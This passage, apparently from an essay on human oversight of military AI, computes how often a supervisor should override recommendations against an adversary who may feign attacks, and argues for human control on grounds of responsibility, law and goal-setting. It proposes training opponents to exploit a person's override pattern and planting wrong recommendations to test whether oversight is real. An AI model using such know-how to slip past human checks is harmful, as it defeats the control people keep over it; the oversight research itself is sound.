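If the supervisor overrides with probability x, the expected loss is a(1 − x) when the enemy attacks and bx when it only pretends. The enemy gains nothing by choosing one over the other when these losses are equal, at x = a / (a + b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the supervisor should override 80 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.2. Always overriding would lose 0.25 against an enemy who always pretends, and never overriding would lose 1 against one who always attacks.

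Few armies would want officers to decide at random, and the example assumes that officers can't tell the two cases apart. An officer who could check would do much better, so extra time or an independent source of information may help more than unpredictability. No published experiment appears to have trained an opponent against a person's pattern of overrides. Researchers could run one in Go by training the adversary against teams of KataGo and an amateur instead of KataGo alone.

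### Overrides kept for other reasons

People sometimes keep the final decision for reasons other than better results. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation. In those cases the right measure is augmentation, meaning whether the person does better with AI than without it, and a lack of synergy is no argument for removing the human. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Evidence that a program made fewer mistakes would not by itself refute that position.

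Responsibility is one such reason. Sparrow and Henschke ask whom parents should blame if a machine sends their child into battle and the child dies. They expect the law to assign responsibility to someone further up the chain of command, whether or not that person chose the particular action. They also discuss the moral objection that machines should never decide to risk human lives. Chess ratings have no bearing on either issue, because nobody is held responsible for the loss of a chess piece.

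The rules of chess also fix the goal, so game results cannot show whether people or machines are better at choosing goals. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect people to remain useful in setting objectives and in governance, even where their involvement would make individual decisions worse.

Game results can still help to estimate how much requiring human approval worsens decisions. If the effect is small, a government may reasonably accept it in return for clear responsibility, but it should know that it is doing so. *Humanwashing* (2026) calls a typical definition of "human in the loop" so vague as to be practically meaningless, and criticises the assumption that a human in the loop guarantees both oversight and better performance.

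Military exercises could test whether the person has any real control. The organisers would plant wrong recommendations among the machine's normal ones and count how many of each the person refused. If the person accepted almost all the wrong ones, they would still be legally responsible for what the machine did but would have little influence on it.
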